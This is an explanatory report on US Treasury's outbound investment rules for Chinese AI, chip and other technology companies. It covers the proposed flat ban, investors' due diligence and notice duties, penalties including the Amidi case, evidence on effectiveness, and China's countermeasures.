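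A company formed by American investors and a Chinese drugmaker to develop a medicine would look very much like a joint venture with a Chinese partner, even if it were set up in Delaware. The parties could reduce the risk of the rule covering the deal by paying the drugmaker only in cash and royalties, but the drugmaker would then give up its share of the profit if investors later sold the company for a high price.

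AI licences work the same way. An American software company can pay a Beijing lab to use its model, with fees that rise as the company's customers use it more. If the lab adds warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, the warrants are a contingent equity interest and the software company has to check them as an investment.

### Four deals under both sets of rules

In these invented examples, none of the companies is on a government list and none has military, intelligence or surveillance customers.

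1. A San Francisco fund pays $5 million for 1% of an unlisted Beijing lab. The lab's largest model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.
2. The same fund pays $5 million for new shares in a Chinese AI lab that is already listed in Hong Kong. The shares are of the class that trades there and carry no special rights.
3. An American manufacturer puts $20 million into a joint venture in Malaysia with a Chinese company. The venture will package 55 nm chips for washing machines by ordinary methods.
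4. A Seattle engineer invests $30,000 in an unlisted Shenzhen startup that trains small models to control robots.

| Deal | Current rules | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million in an unlisted AI lab | Notifiable | Banned |
| $5 million of new shares in a listed AI lab | Exempt | Exempt, if Treasury keeps its guidance on new shares |
| $20 million in a chip-packaging venture | Notifiable | Notifiable |
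| $30,000 in a robotics startup | Notifiable | Banned, unless the $50,000 threshold also lifts bans |

The joint venture is the largest of the four investments and the only one for which the manufacturer would continue to file a notice. The manufacturer would still have to check the Chinese partner's affiliates against the government lists before signing.

The San Francisco fund would supply the same amount of new money to a Chinese AI lab in either deal. If the Beijing lab later listed in Hong Kong and sold more shares, the fund could invest its $5 million then.

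## Checking a deal, notifying Treasury and the penalties for error

A target company usually knows far better than the investor whether the rules cover it. An American fund can look up the company's address, but it has to ask who can dismiss the chief executive, what models the engineers are training and who buys the product. The company may answer badly or not at all, so Treasury judges investors on what they knew and what they would have learned from a proper check.

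### What an investor has to know

Buying shares in a private company is a covered transaction only if the buyer knows at the time that the company is a covered foreign person. The current rules define knowledge broadly to include actual knowledge of a fact, awareness that the fact is highly probable, and "reason to know" of it.

Suppose an American fund is considering Brightarm, an invented company in Hangzhou that sells warehouse software. Brightarm has also trained a small model to control robot arms, so investing in it currently requires a notice to Treasury. If the founder mentions the model at a meeting, the fund has actual knowledge of it. If she says only that the company is "moving into robotics", and half its job adverts are for engineers who train robots, the fund is aware of a high probability that such a model exists. If nobody at the fund asks about robots, but Brightarm's website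 has a video of its software moving an arm, the fund has reason to know.

An honest investor is most likely to go wrong in the last case. Part 850's knowledge standard, § 850.104 (WilmerHale, 2024), allows Treasury to find that an investor had reason to know a fact if the investor failed to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal. An investor who made such an inquiry but was deceived by the target generally doesn't have the knowledge that would make the purchase a covered transaction.

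The draft keeps concepts from Part 850 where they fit the COINS Act, so investors should expect a similar standard in the final rule.

### What a reasonable inquiry involves

Treasury has no fixed checklist. It considers what the investor and its lawyers asked, which promises they sought from the target, and whether they looked for public and private information, including in commercial databases. It also considers whether they ignored warning signs or deliberately avoided finding something out.

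For a private Chinese technology company, a sensible check would cover at least the following:

| Subject | What to ask | Documents to request |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to China | Who holds the shares, votes and board seats at each level? Where do the managers work? | Shareholder register, articles of association, shareholder agreements, group accounts |
| AI | Which models has the company trained or altered, and with how much compute? | Technical reports, cloud-computing bills, training records |
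| Chips | What does it design or make, and at which node? | Data sheets, contracts with chip factories |
| Customers | Do the military, police or intelligence services buy the product, or does the company hope they will? | Customer list, government tenders, sales presentations |
| Government lists | Is the target on one? | Company names in Chinese and English, checked against the lists on the day of closing |
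| Plans | What will the company do with the money? | Budget, pitch deck, job adverts |

The group accounts are used to apply the test that covers a parent company if most of its revenue, income or spending comes from covered Chinese companies. Egan and colleagues note that the COINS Act omits this test and relies on direct or indirect ownership of 50%, but they doubt the change will matter much once Treasury has written its rules.

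Under the proposal, training compute would no longer matter, but an investor would need to ask whether anyone at the target company had trained a model for any purpose, including internal use. The investor would also have to look for contracts that give a Chinese person power over management, and check the target's affiliates against the lists.

The contract should cover what the investor can't confirm from documents. An investor would normally ask the company to warrant that it is not a covered foreign person or, if it is one, to describe its listed work accurately. The investor also needs a promise that the company will supply the information for a notice, and a right to withhold later payments if they become illegal. Lenders have a similar interest, because a bank that takes shares as security may end up owning them. LSTA's *Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), an advisory from the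 American loan market's trade association, offers sample clauses for credit and pledge agreements.

A warranty alone is weak evidence of a proper check. If Brightarm warrants that it does no robotics work and the video is still on its website, the fund has a signed statement and a good reason to disbelieve it. Other signs of a poor check include:

- The company's lawyer answers every question by repeating the words of the regulation and never describes the product.
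- The investor reads the English website but not the Chinese one, which advertises to police departments.
- A partner tells the technical staff not to ask about military customers.
- The investor writes up the file after closing, when Treasury has already called.

Checking a deal can be difficult. China has restricted foreign access to some corporate databases, and in March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five employees. A target company may therefore withhold information because it fears Chinese law rather than because its business is suspicious. Treasury still lists a refusal to provide information as a warning sign, so an investor who goes ahead should record the reason for the refusal and look for the same facts elsewhere.

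An investor who still can't tell whether a deal is notifiable or outside the program can file a notice to be safe. That doesn't work if the deal might be banned, because filing would alert Treasury to the deal without making it lawful. The draft would leave many more AI investors unable to rely on filing when in doubt. Today a fund that is unsure whether a company's small model meets one of the notice tests can file anyway. Under a flat ban, a fund that was unsure whether the company had developed a model at all would have to find out or not invest.

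### When a fact emerges after closing

Suppose the fund checks Brightarm properly, but Brightarm hides the robot model. Six months after closing, an engineer mentions it to the fund. The fund now has actual knowledge of a fact that would have made the purchase a covered transaction, and it has 30 days to notify Treasury. The notice must identify the fact, explain why the fund didn't know it before, and describe the checks the fund made, which will be hard if it kept no record of its questions.

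The same duty applies if the hidden fact would have put the deal under the ban. If Brightarm had been developing its software for the army, the fund would have to report the purchase within 30 days of learning this. The discovery doesn't turn an honest purchase into a violation, but Treasury can examine whether the fund should have known. The fund also couldn't buy more shares, because it would now know about the army work.

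If Brightarm had no robot model at closing and built one a year later, the fund would have nothing to report about its original purchase, but it would have to check the company again before investing more. It is useful for the company to promise to warn investors before it starts listed work, since a fund may otherwise rely on an outdated check when it joins the next funding round.

### Filing a notice

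An investor files through an online portal on Treasury's website, no later than 30 days after the deal closes. For a deal that closes on 10 December 2026, the last day is 9 January 2027. An investor may also file before closing, but must then update the notice within 30 days of closing if anything material changed.

The notice covers:

- the investor, with contact details and a description of its business
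- the deal, with its commercial reason, structure, completion date and value, and an explanation of how the investor calculated the value
- the stake, votes and board seats that the investor and its affiliates hold afterwards
- the target, with an ownership chart, the reason it counts as a covered foreign person, its listed work, and the known uses and users of its products
- for most chip companies, the process node

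Most of this information has to come from the target, Brightarm, which has little reason to hurry once it has the money. Its promise to supply the information therefore belongs in the contract.

The investor's chief executive or another authorised person must certify that the notice is accurate and complete. An investor who later discovers a material error or omission has 30 days to correct it. The investor must keep the notice and supporting documents for ten years, the same time the government has to bring a case under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind the current program. Congress extended that limit from five years to ten in 2024.

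Treasury may reply with questions. It generally keeps notices confidential, but can share them with other agencies and allied governments where national security requires it.

According to Rhodium Group, the proposal would give American executives at foreign companies a personal duty to file. This is its largest change to notification. An executive would need the target's ownership chart, information about its products and the deal's closing date. Her employer has no duty to collect these, so she should agree with its lawyers on how she will get them before she starts work on the deal.

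### Asking Treasury before the deal

Investors can already contact Treasury, and many have. Treasury also mentions answers to more than 50 frequently asked questions. These help with general points, such as the treatment of new shares in listed companies, but the fund can't tell from them whether Brightarm is covered.

The confidential advisory-opinion procedure that the COINS Act requires could do that, at least for the ban. Egan and colleagues expect the procedure to be narrow.

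The value of Treasury's feedback would depend on details that Treasury has to settle. The feedback is non-binding, so officials could change their minds after the investor had paid. But Treasury would find it awkward to punish an investor who had disclosed all the facts and followed its answer. Speed may matter more, because a startup's funding round can close in three weeks, and an opinion that took two months would be useful only for large or slow deals.

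The flat AI ban would probably increase demand for Treasury's opinions. Many investors would want to know whether a target that fine-tunes someone else's model "develops" an SI system, and only Treasury could give an authoritative answer. If Treasury published its opinions without the parties' names, one answer could serve hundreds of investors. Otherwise officials may receive the same question repeatedly.

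### Deals that overlap the change of rules

In guidance that HSF Kramer quotes, Treasury told parties to keep complying fully with Part 850, including by filing required notices, until it issues new regulations.

Deals that start under Part 850 and finish under Part 851 are harder to plan. The draft would apply the old rules to what investors did while those rules were in force, but a deal can take months, and which rules cover it depends on which step counts. When Part 850 took effect in January 2025, Treasury used the completion date, so a purchase signed in December 2024 and closed in February 2025 was covered. The main exception was for money an investor was already bound to pay into a fund.

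The table applies the same approach to a currently notifiable $5 million stake in an unlisted Chinese AI lab. It assumes that the flat ban survives and the new rules take effect on 1 June 2027, an invented date.

| What happens | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The deal closes on 20 May 2027 | Notifiable under the current rules, with the notice due by 19 June |
| The investor signs in April and closes in July | Banned |
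| The investor pays $2 million for shares in April and $3 million for more shares in September | First purchase notifiable, second banned |
| The investor closes in April and exercises a right to buy more shares in 2028 | First purchase notifiable, second banned |
| The investor closes in April and sells in 2028 | Purchase notifiable, sale unrestricted |

An investor who signs a contract in April could be required by July to make a payment that the rule forbids. The contract should let either side withdraw without penalty if the purchase becomes illegal before closing. The final rule could also protect deals with binding contracts. Treasury may hesitate to protect contracts signed after 22 October, because investors could rush to sign before the ban takes effect. Contracts signed before the proposal have a better claim to protection.

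The later payments may cause more losses than the unclosed deals. Venture investors often pay in stages as a startup meets its targets, and a lab that was counting on the second $3 million would have to find it elsewhere. The American fund would keep its shares, but its percentage of the company would shrink if other investors provided the money.

### Fines, prison and forced sales

An investor can break the rules by making a banned investment, failing to file, giving Treasury false or incomplete information, or structuring a deal to evade them. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* describes these violations and the factors that affect the size of a penalty.

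IEEPA sets the maximum civil penalty at a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Treasury raised the fixed amount from $368,136 to $377,700 per violation in January 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). That figure was valid until 14 January 2026. The amount in force today is unlikely to be much higher, since the 2025 increase was less than $10,000. Treasury posts the current amount on the program's website.

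With the 2025 figure, the maximum fine for any deal above $188,850 is twice the deal's value, or $10 million for a $5 million investment. The same formula applies to banned investments and late notices, so in theory a fund could owe $10 million for failing to report a purchase that it was allowed to make. Treasury can consider the type of violation when it sets the actual fine.

Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. A fund that misjudges a chip's process node in good faith therefore faces little risk of prosecution, but a partner who asks a target to remove its army contracts from the customer list could be prosecuted. A court can fine a violator up to $1 million and imprison an individual for up to 20 years, according to the text of § 850.701 reproduced by CustomsMobile. The Treasury Secretary can refer suspected crimes to the Attorney General.

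Treasury can also void a prohibited transaction or force the investor to sell. A forced sale of a large stake could cost the investor more than the fine. Buyers would know the investor had to sell, the other shareholders might have a right to approve the buyer, and the company's most likely Chinese purchasers could wait for the price to fall. The power applies to prohibited transactions, so an investor who only missed a filing would normally keep the shares.

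Investors who report their own violations can receive a lower penalty. Treasury considers how prompt and complete the disclosure is, and whether officials already knew about the conduct. It also has a tips line, so an investor who delays risks losing this credit if a former employee or a rival bidder reports the violation first.

Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, expects the coming changes to be "more enforcement-minded", according to the Associated Press.

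### The Amidi case

Amidi, LLC is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley company that invests in startups and introduces them to large corporations. On 19 April 2025, less than four months after the program began, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix, a private company that develops AI for robots. Amidi didn't notify Treasury of the investment.

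The investment itself was lawful. A notice was due because of the way several rules combine:

1. **Investor.** The Chinese fund was not a US person, but Amidi was. Because Amidi controlled the fund, it had to report any investment by the fund that would be notifiable if an American made it.
2. **Target.** Noematrix is a Shanghai company, which is enough to establish the tie to China.
3. **Technology.** Noematrix develops AI and robotics. Treasury treated the deal as notifiable, most likely because the company intended its AI to control robots.
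4. **Deal type.** The fund invested in a private company, so the exemption for public securities didn't apply, and Part 850 has no minimum deal size.
5. **Filing.** If the deal was completed on the day of the investment, Amidi had until 19 May 2025.

Treasury found the deal through its regular market monitoring, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*. Simpson Thacher reports that Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, and announced it on 7 October. The proposed rule followed 15 days later.

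The $200,000 fine was about 2.2 times the size of the investment and 53% of the 2025 fixed maximum. Treasury could impose a fine this large only because the law caps fines at the fixed maximum or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher. Twice the value of this deal was $184,956.

The penalty makes more sense as a punishment for not having a system to catch such deals than for the missing form itself. It looks harsh for a missing form about a lawful investment, because the program was new, the sum was tiny by venture capital standards, and the announcement doesn't allege that the money did any harm. But a fine in proportion to the deal would have had little effect on a business like Plug and Play, which makes many small investments. If missing a notice cost a few thousand dollars, paying an occasional fine could be cheaper than checking every startup.

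Treasury mentioned aggravating and mitigating factors in its announcement but didn't explain which ones counted for or against Amidi when it set the amount at $200,000. Another investor who discovers a missed notice can't tell from the case how much they would save by reporting it promptly. Treasury could encourage more disclosures by publishing its reasoning in future cases.

### The same investment under the proposed rule

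Noematrix would almost certainly count as a developer of an SI system, so the draft would move the investment from the notice tier to the ban. The $50,000 threshold wouldn't help, because the fund invested nearly twice that. For a smaller investment, the result would depend on whether the threshold applies to bans as well as notices:

| Fund's investment in Noematrix | Current rules | Proposed rule, if the threshold applies only to notices | Proposed rule, if it also lifts bans |
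|---|---|---|---|
| $92,478 | Notifiable | Banned | Banned |
| $45,000 | Notifiable | Banned | Allowed without a notice |

Amidi's own duty would change too, from filing a notice to taking all reasonable steps to stop the fund. If Amidi had trained the fund's managers, required them to clear AI investments with its lawyers and checked that they did so, it could have a good defence even if one manager ignored the instructions. Without such controls, its violation would be more serious than under the current rule, but the maximum fine would be the same.

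Treasury might also want the fund to sell its Noematrix shares. Treasury's power to force a sale is clearest when an American investor made the banned purchase directly. In this case a Chinese fund would own the shares, so Treasury would probably have to act through Amidi's control of the fund, and Chinese law could hinder this.

Any Americans among the fund's managers would have a separate problem under the draft, because they would be directing a banned investment by a foreign fund. Amidi's controls would not excuse them if they knowingly approved it.

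## Do the curbs slow Chinese AI and chip development?

The program can slow Chinese AI and chip development only if three things are true:

1. American investors supply money or know-how that Chinese companies can't easily get elsewhere.
2. The rules stop Americans from supplying it.
3. Chinese companies then develop technology of military value more slowly.

There are decent data on the first point, a few clues about the second and very little evidence on the third. No published study appears to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of China's downturn and investors' general caution. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the program has succeeded or failed.

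### American money before the program

Between 2015 and 2021, 167 American investors took part in 401 funding deals for Chinese AI companies, according to the commercial database Crunchbase. That was 17% of the 2,299 deals on record. These deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the $110 billion Chinese AI companies raised in those years.

The 37% overstates the American contribution because it includes the full value of every round that an American investor joined. If a Californian fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round and Chinese investors supply the rest, the whole $100 million counts. The records don't show how much of the $40.2 billion came from American investors.

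Deals with an American participant raised about $100 million on average, compared with about $37 million for other deals. American backing may have helped these companies raise more, or American funds may have picked companies that were already attracting large sums.

Chinese companies also had plenty of money available at home. Chinese investors acting alone made 92% of the deals that had no American investor, and supplied at least 71% of the money in those deals.

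Know-how is harder to measure. About 91% of the American deals were at the venture stage, when a company is young and an investor's advice and contacts matter most. Given how venture capital usually works, it is plausible that American investors pass on valuable know-how, but the deal data aren't enough to test this because they don't record what help an investor gave, such as introducing the founders to customers.

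### A decline that began before the rules

S&P Global (2024) reported that funding rounds in mainland China with American venture investors fell from $8.26 billion in 2022 to $3.93 billion in 2023, the lowest total since 2013, and that the number of deals fell from 216 to 116. This decline came more than a year before the US rules took effect.

Americans supplied more than 20% of Chinese startup funding in 2017–2018 and less than 2% in early 2025, according to figures from the data company Dealroom reported by the newsletter China Innovation Watch. The rules were less than three months old by then, so they can't have caused most of the fall directly.

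The rules may have caused some of the slump before they took effect. Washington had debated outbound controls for years, and a fund that expects a ban has good reason to leave early. In June 2023, two months before President Biden's executive order, the prominent American venture firm Sequoia Capital announced that it would split off its Chinese business. A study that compared investment just before and just after January 2025 would miss such decisions, while one that started from the 2021 peak would count the whole slump as an effect of the rules.

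The slump in Asian venture capital had several other causes. Fortune (2025) attributed it to high interest rates, geopolitical tension and China's weak economy. Asian deal activity in 2024 was 42% below its 2021 peak, but activity worldwide was also down 37%, so most of the fall was not specific to Asia.

Investors also lost interest in Chinese funds generally, including those unrelated to AI or chips. Nine funds focused on mainland China raised a total of $350 million in the first half of 2025, compared with $24.88 billion in all of 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). Private equity fundraising worldwide was picking up at the time.

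China's share of global venture funding fell from about 14% in January–November 2024 to about 7% in the same months of 2025, the program's first year, while its share of deals rose from about 15% to 17%. The figures come from the data company GlobalData, in Crowdfund Insider's *China VC Funding Declines YoY During Jan-Nov ’25 But Deal Volume Surges* (2025). The rules might have produced this pattern by stopping Americans from making large investments. But American AI labs were also raising very large rounds in 2025, which increased the global total and would have reduced China's share even if Chinese companies had raised as much as before.

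### How a study could isolate the effect

Difference-in-differences, a standard method for this kind of problem, compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a similar group that it doesn't.

Suppose Americans took part in 10% of Chinese AI rounds before the rules and 4% afterwards. Over the same period, their share of Chinese biotech rounds, which the current rules don't cover, fell from 10% to 7%. The downturn affected both sectors, so the fall of 3 percentage points in biotech is an estimate of what would have happened in AI anyway. The other 3 points of the fall in AI would be the effect of the rules. (These figures are invented.)

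*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applies the method to patents and earlier US technology restrictions, not to the investment rules. In the restricted fields, American applications at the Chinese patent office fell by 12% to 40% compared with other fields. Applications from other foreigners and from Chinese inventors did not fall significantly.

A similar study of the investment rules, comparing AI and chip companies with biotech companies, would count some of the effect of export controls as an effect of the investment rules. Washington tightened export controls on chips in 2022, 2023 and 2024, which made many Chinese AI and chip companies worse investments regardless of the investment rules but didn't hurt biotech companies in the same way. The sample would also be small. If Americans joined only 116 Chinese funding rounds across all sectors in 2023, a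 handful of deals could change the result.

The proposal might give researchers a better test of the effect of investment curbs. Biotechnology would go from no coverage to a ban in one step, without years of chip controls that could also affect the results, although the BIOSECURE Act's restrictions on federal contracts come at around the same time and could make the effect harder to isolate. Baseline data should come from before 22 October 2026, because investors may have begun to pull back once they read the draft.

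### Who funds Chinese AI and chip companies now

Foreign investors of all nationalities supplied 7.1% of the money in Chinese AI venture deals in 2025, down from peaks near 10%, and took part in fewer than 3% of the deals, according to Crowdfund Insider's *China’s AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors*. Government-backed investors took part in more than 140 AI deals that year, many more than before.

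The same change is visible outside AI. Government-affiliated investment companies joined roughly 16% of Chinese funding rounds in one recent quarter, up from less than 5% a decade earlier, according to PitchBook data in KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*. About half the money startups raised in the late 2010s was in dollars, but that share has since fallen.

PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) describes companies and state-linked funds as playing a larger part in keeping deals going. It also notes that AI funding has held up better than Chinese venture capital as a whole, which has dropped sharply since 2021. Any loss of foreign investment doesn't seem to have left the AI sector shorter of money than other Chinese startups.

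The Chinese state has far more money for chips than American venture firms ever offered. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. That is roughly 12 times the value of all 2023 funding rounds in Chinese companies, across every sector, that included American investors, although the fund will spend its money over many years.

Some leading AI companies never needed foreign venture capital. DeepSeek, the lab whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the lab's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

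Both sides of the debate can cite SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company. Its American backers included Qualcomm and the private equity firm Silver Lake. In 2019 the Commerce Department put SenseTime on the Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. So American money had helped build the kind of company that Congress worries about. In December 2021, days before SenseTime was due to list in Hong Kong, Treasury barred Americans from buying its shares. The company postponed the listing, excluded American buyers and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, much of it from Chinese state-backed investors.

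However, a large, famous company can find other buyers more easily than a startup with ten employees. State money is also an imperfect substitute, because local governments often want a factory or office in their city in return, and many state funds require the right to get their money back if the company misses its targets. A founder bound by those terms may take fewer technical risks than one with a patient American investor. American funds could once also offer a route to American customers and a New York listing, but tensions between the two countries have made both less useful to a Chinese chip designer.

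The data may also understate how much American money remains. Sequoia's former Chinese business, now called HongShan, counts as a Chinese investor, but American institutions put money into its funds before the split. A new investment by such a fund can include American money even if no American investor is on the shareholder list.

### Do the rules stop the investment that remains?

The program received roughly 100 notices in its first 21 months, or about 57 a year. Crunchbase's records for 2015–2021 also average about 57 deals a year.

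The match is a coincidence, because the two counts measure different things. The notices cover chips as well as AI, include joint ventures and new subsidiaries, and may count a round twice if two Americans join it. They also leave out AI investments that met none of the tests. The match makes it hard to argue that Americans have left altogether, but it doesn't show that investment has held steady.

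The program is supposed to make investors abandon deals, but the number of notices can't show how many they abandoned because of the ban. It also doesn't show how much money the reported investments involve. A hundred investments would total about $9 million if each were the size of Amidi's, or $5 billion if each were $50 million.

Egan and colleagues at Skadden wrote in January 2026 that they didn't expect the COINS Act to have a major effect on American investment abroad. They also expected Treasury to stay close to the existing rules, but its October draft did not, so their forecast is of little use in judging the draft's effects.

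Treasury's ability to catch violations also matters, and the program is small. Treasury requested $7.528 million and seven full-time staff for it for the 2026 fiscal year, according to *Departmental Offices Salaries and Expenses*. That is about a twentieth of the $150 million a year Congress authorised in the COINS Act. The requested amount is around $130,000 per notice, though it also has to pay for guidance, market monitoring and rule-writing.

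The budget documents for 2027 don't suggest rapid growth in the outbound investment program. U.S. Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* lists staffing increases, but none specifically for outbound investment. The same request includes $25.5 million and 70 staff for CFIUS, which needs more people because it reviews deals one by one. Spending on the outbound program's computer systems would fall from $7.685 million in 2025 to $3.828 million in 2027, according to U.S. Treasury's *Departmental Offices Salaries and Expenses FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. Part of that drop is in development spending, which normally falls once a system is running.

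Treasury made these requests before it published the draft, which would also require officials to watch the whole biotechnology sector and find illegal AI investments without the help of notices. Seven people can't follow every funding round in China, but they may not need to, because large American institutions have lawyers, want to protect their reputations, and will mostly obey a clear ban without anyone checking. Individuals and small funds are the most likely to invest illegally without being caught, and they often have the most useful technical contacts.

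### Would less American money mean weaker technology?

The closest comparison is with export controls on chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a processor Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US restrictions. The controls limited which chips DeepSeek could buy, and its engineers adapted to the ones still available.

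Money should be easier for Chinese companies to replace than chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI processors, and Washington has influence over most of them, but a Chinese company can pay its engineers just as well with money from Chinese investors as from American ones. If chip controls have had only a partial effect, investment controls will probably have a smaller one.

DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, based on roughly 2.8 million processor-hours at $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and buying the chips. Supporters of the rules can argue that even a modest American investment could pay for a powerful model's final training run. Opponents can reply that almost any investor could replace such a small sum. That reply is more convincing for a lab with a track record than for an unknown team that can't get a meeting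 with a state fund.

Chip controls can weaken or strengthen the effect of investment curbs. Another $100 million does little for a lab that can't buy enough processors at any price. If a lab can rent computing power abroad or buy scarce chips at a high markup, it needs more money than an American competitor for the same amount of computing. Investment curbs would hurt that lab more, unless Washington also blocks those sources.

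In the chip industry, the effect depends on the kind of company. An advanced chip factory can cost more than $10 billion, which is far too much for venture capital, so the state, banks and the stock market pay for it. A startup that designs chips might need only $50 million to get its first product made, so losing an American fund could delay the product by a year or put the company out of business.

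Even then, the military effect is uncertain. If a startup fails, its engineers may join Huawei and continue the same work. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* found that after the earlier restrictions, Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, but their applications at home didn't fall significantly. It attributes the drop abroad to weaker incentives to innovate once the American market shrank. Patents are also a poor measure of military strength, since armies keep their best inventions secret.

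The rules have probably slowed some young companies but had little effect on the leading labs and chipmakers. This is an inference from who funds each group, and a good study could overturn it.

### Three positions on the policy

Supporters can defend the rule without showing that the curbs have already hurt China, because it could matter more later. American investors may now be a small part of the market, but they could come back, since Chinese AI companies are attractive to investors again and relations between the two governments could improve. The rule would then stop much more money than it would today. In the meantime, Americans would give up little because few of them are investing. Craig Singleton also told the Associated Press that the proposal "sends an important signal to markets" that Washington is watching where American money goes.

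This is a better argument than the claim that China depends on American capital, which the data don't support. It is strongest for frontier AI labs and companies with military customers. It is weaker for the wide range of harmless companies covered by the flat AI ban, where the possible gain is small and checking is costly. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told the Associated Press that companies would need "more substantial compliance programs", which they would have to pay for even if they never made a banned investment.

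Some supporters also argue on moral grounds that Americans shouldn't profit from a company that builds tools for repression, even if somebody else would fund it. Congress mentioned surveillance states and human rights abuses in the COINS Act alongside military modernisation. This argument doesn't depend on how much American capital other investors would replace, but it justifies a ban on investing in surveillance companies much better than one on investing in makers of warehouse robots.

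Some members of Congress want the rules to cover portfolio investment (passive holdings of shares and bonds) too, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would make sense if the aim is to deny China capital. One large Hong Kong listing, such as Zhipu's or MiniMax's, can raise more than a startup would get from dozens of venture funds, and the exemption for public securities lets Americans buy the shares once they trade.

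But passive money is also the easiest kind to replace, as SenseTime's listing showed. A broader ban might mainly transfer the shares to other investors at a slightly lower price, and American pension funds would bear some of the cost. No one has published how much of the new money in these listings came from Americans, which weakens the case for a broader ban.

The Congressional Research Service reports that business groups have supported the program's narrow approach but fear that foreign companies will take any market share American companies lose in China. If a Japanese company forms a joint venture that an American company had to refuse, the Chinese partner still gets its factory. The American company misses out on the profits, and the US government has one less informed source on what the factory makes.

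In AI venture capital, other foreign investors haven't replaced American ones on a large scale. The foreign share as a whole has fallen, and Chinese investors have taken over. There are exceptions, such as the Saudi fund Prosperity7, part of the oil company Aramco's venture business, which reportedly joined a $400 million round for Zhipu in 2024. The patent results fit the business groups' fear better, since American companies filed less in China while other foreign companies filed about as much as before. The fear is also more reasonable for drug companies and manufacturers, which compete for particular laboratories and partners, than for funds that can invest in another country.

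### What would show success or failure

Treasury and outside researchers could test the program with measurements like these:

| Measurement | A sign that the rules work | A sign that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| American share of private rounds, in covered and uncovered sectors | It falls faster in covered sectors | It falls equally in both |
| Money that companies raise after losing an American investor | Smaller rounds, longer gaps or worse terms | Similar rounds with Chinese or other foreign investors |
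| American purchases of new shares in listed AI and chip companies | They stay flat | They rise as private investment falls |
| Technical progress of companies that relied on American investors | They fall behind similar companies that didn't | They keep pace |
| Chinese military and police contracts | Suppliers that lost American funding deliver late or lose business | No difference from other suppliers |

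The second and fourth rows are the most useful because they follow the same companies from the loss of an investor to the effect on their technology. The gap between the best Chinese and American models would be a poor substitute because chips, talent and what American labs do could widen or narrow it even if investment didn't change.

Treasury is well placed to collect some of this information. It already surveys Americans' holdings of foreign securities, and the notices it has received identify companies that researchers could follow for years. It could publish totals by sector, size and type of investor without naming anyone.

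The annual report to Congress must cover notifications and enforcement, but neither would show much about China's progress. The flat ban would end most AI notices, so Treasury would need to record how much Americans are investing while they still have to file those notices.

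## How Beijing, allied governments and Congress could change the rule's effect

On 24 October, within two days of the proposal, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce expressed "grave concern" and "firm opposition", and argued that the draft went against what the two countries' presidents had agreed. China reserved the right to respond with measures of its own, according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026).

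Chinese regulators were already restricting American investment in some of the country's best-known startups. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other regulators told several private technology companies, including the AI labs Moonshot and StepFun, to reject American money in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval, according to Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Regulators decided on similar limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) describes the instructions as part of Beijing's response to Meta's purchase of Manus.

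These accounts rely on unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how strictly regulators apply the instructions. If regulators do apply them, an American fund that wants to buy into Moonshot today can satisfy Treasury by filing a notice, but Moonshot can't take the money without Beijing's permission. The instructions also make it harder to measure what the American rule achieves, because Beijing may already have stopped some of the investment the rule is meant to stop.

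### China's controls on companies, technology and people

China's first cabinet-level regulation devoted to outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers individuals living in China as well as companies, so it can apply to a startup founder. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) says it may also cover a founder who isn't a Chinese citizen if running the business requires time in China.

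China's outbound investment regulation creates a security review for investments abroad, and officials can order investors to undo a deal that has already closed. It also bars investors from moving controlled technology out of the country indirectly, for example by relocating engineers or training foreign staff. A Cayman Islands or Singapore holding company is no longer enough to put a deal beyond Chinese review, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed*. New reporting requirements for outbound investors followed on 1 December, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

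Treasury counts Hong Kong as part of China, while Chinese rules have long treated a mainland company's investment there as outbound. A Beijing lab that moves its parent company to Hong Kong must therefore meet China's outbound investment requirements, and Treasury still considers it a Chinese company.

A second set of controls is still in draft. On 16 October, Beijing proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies: 23 related to AI, 12 to solar power and five to cell and gene therapy. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Beijing therefore proposed a size threshold for AI six days before Treasury proposed to scrap its own. A consultant quoted in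 China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) points out that export controls usually require licensing or registration rather than ban exports. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

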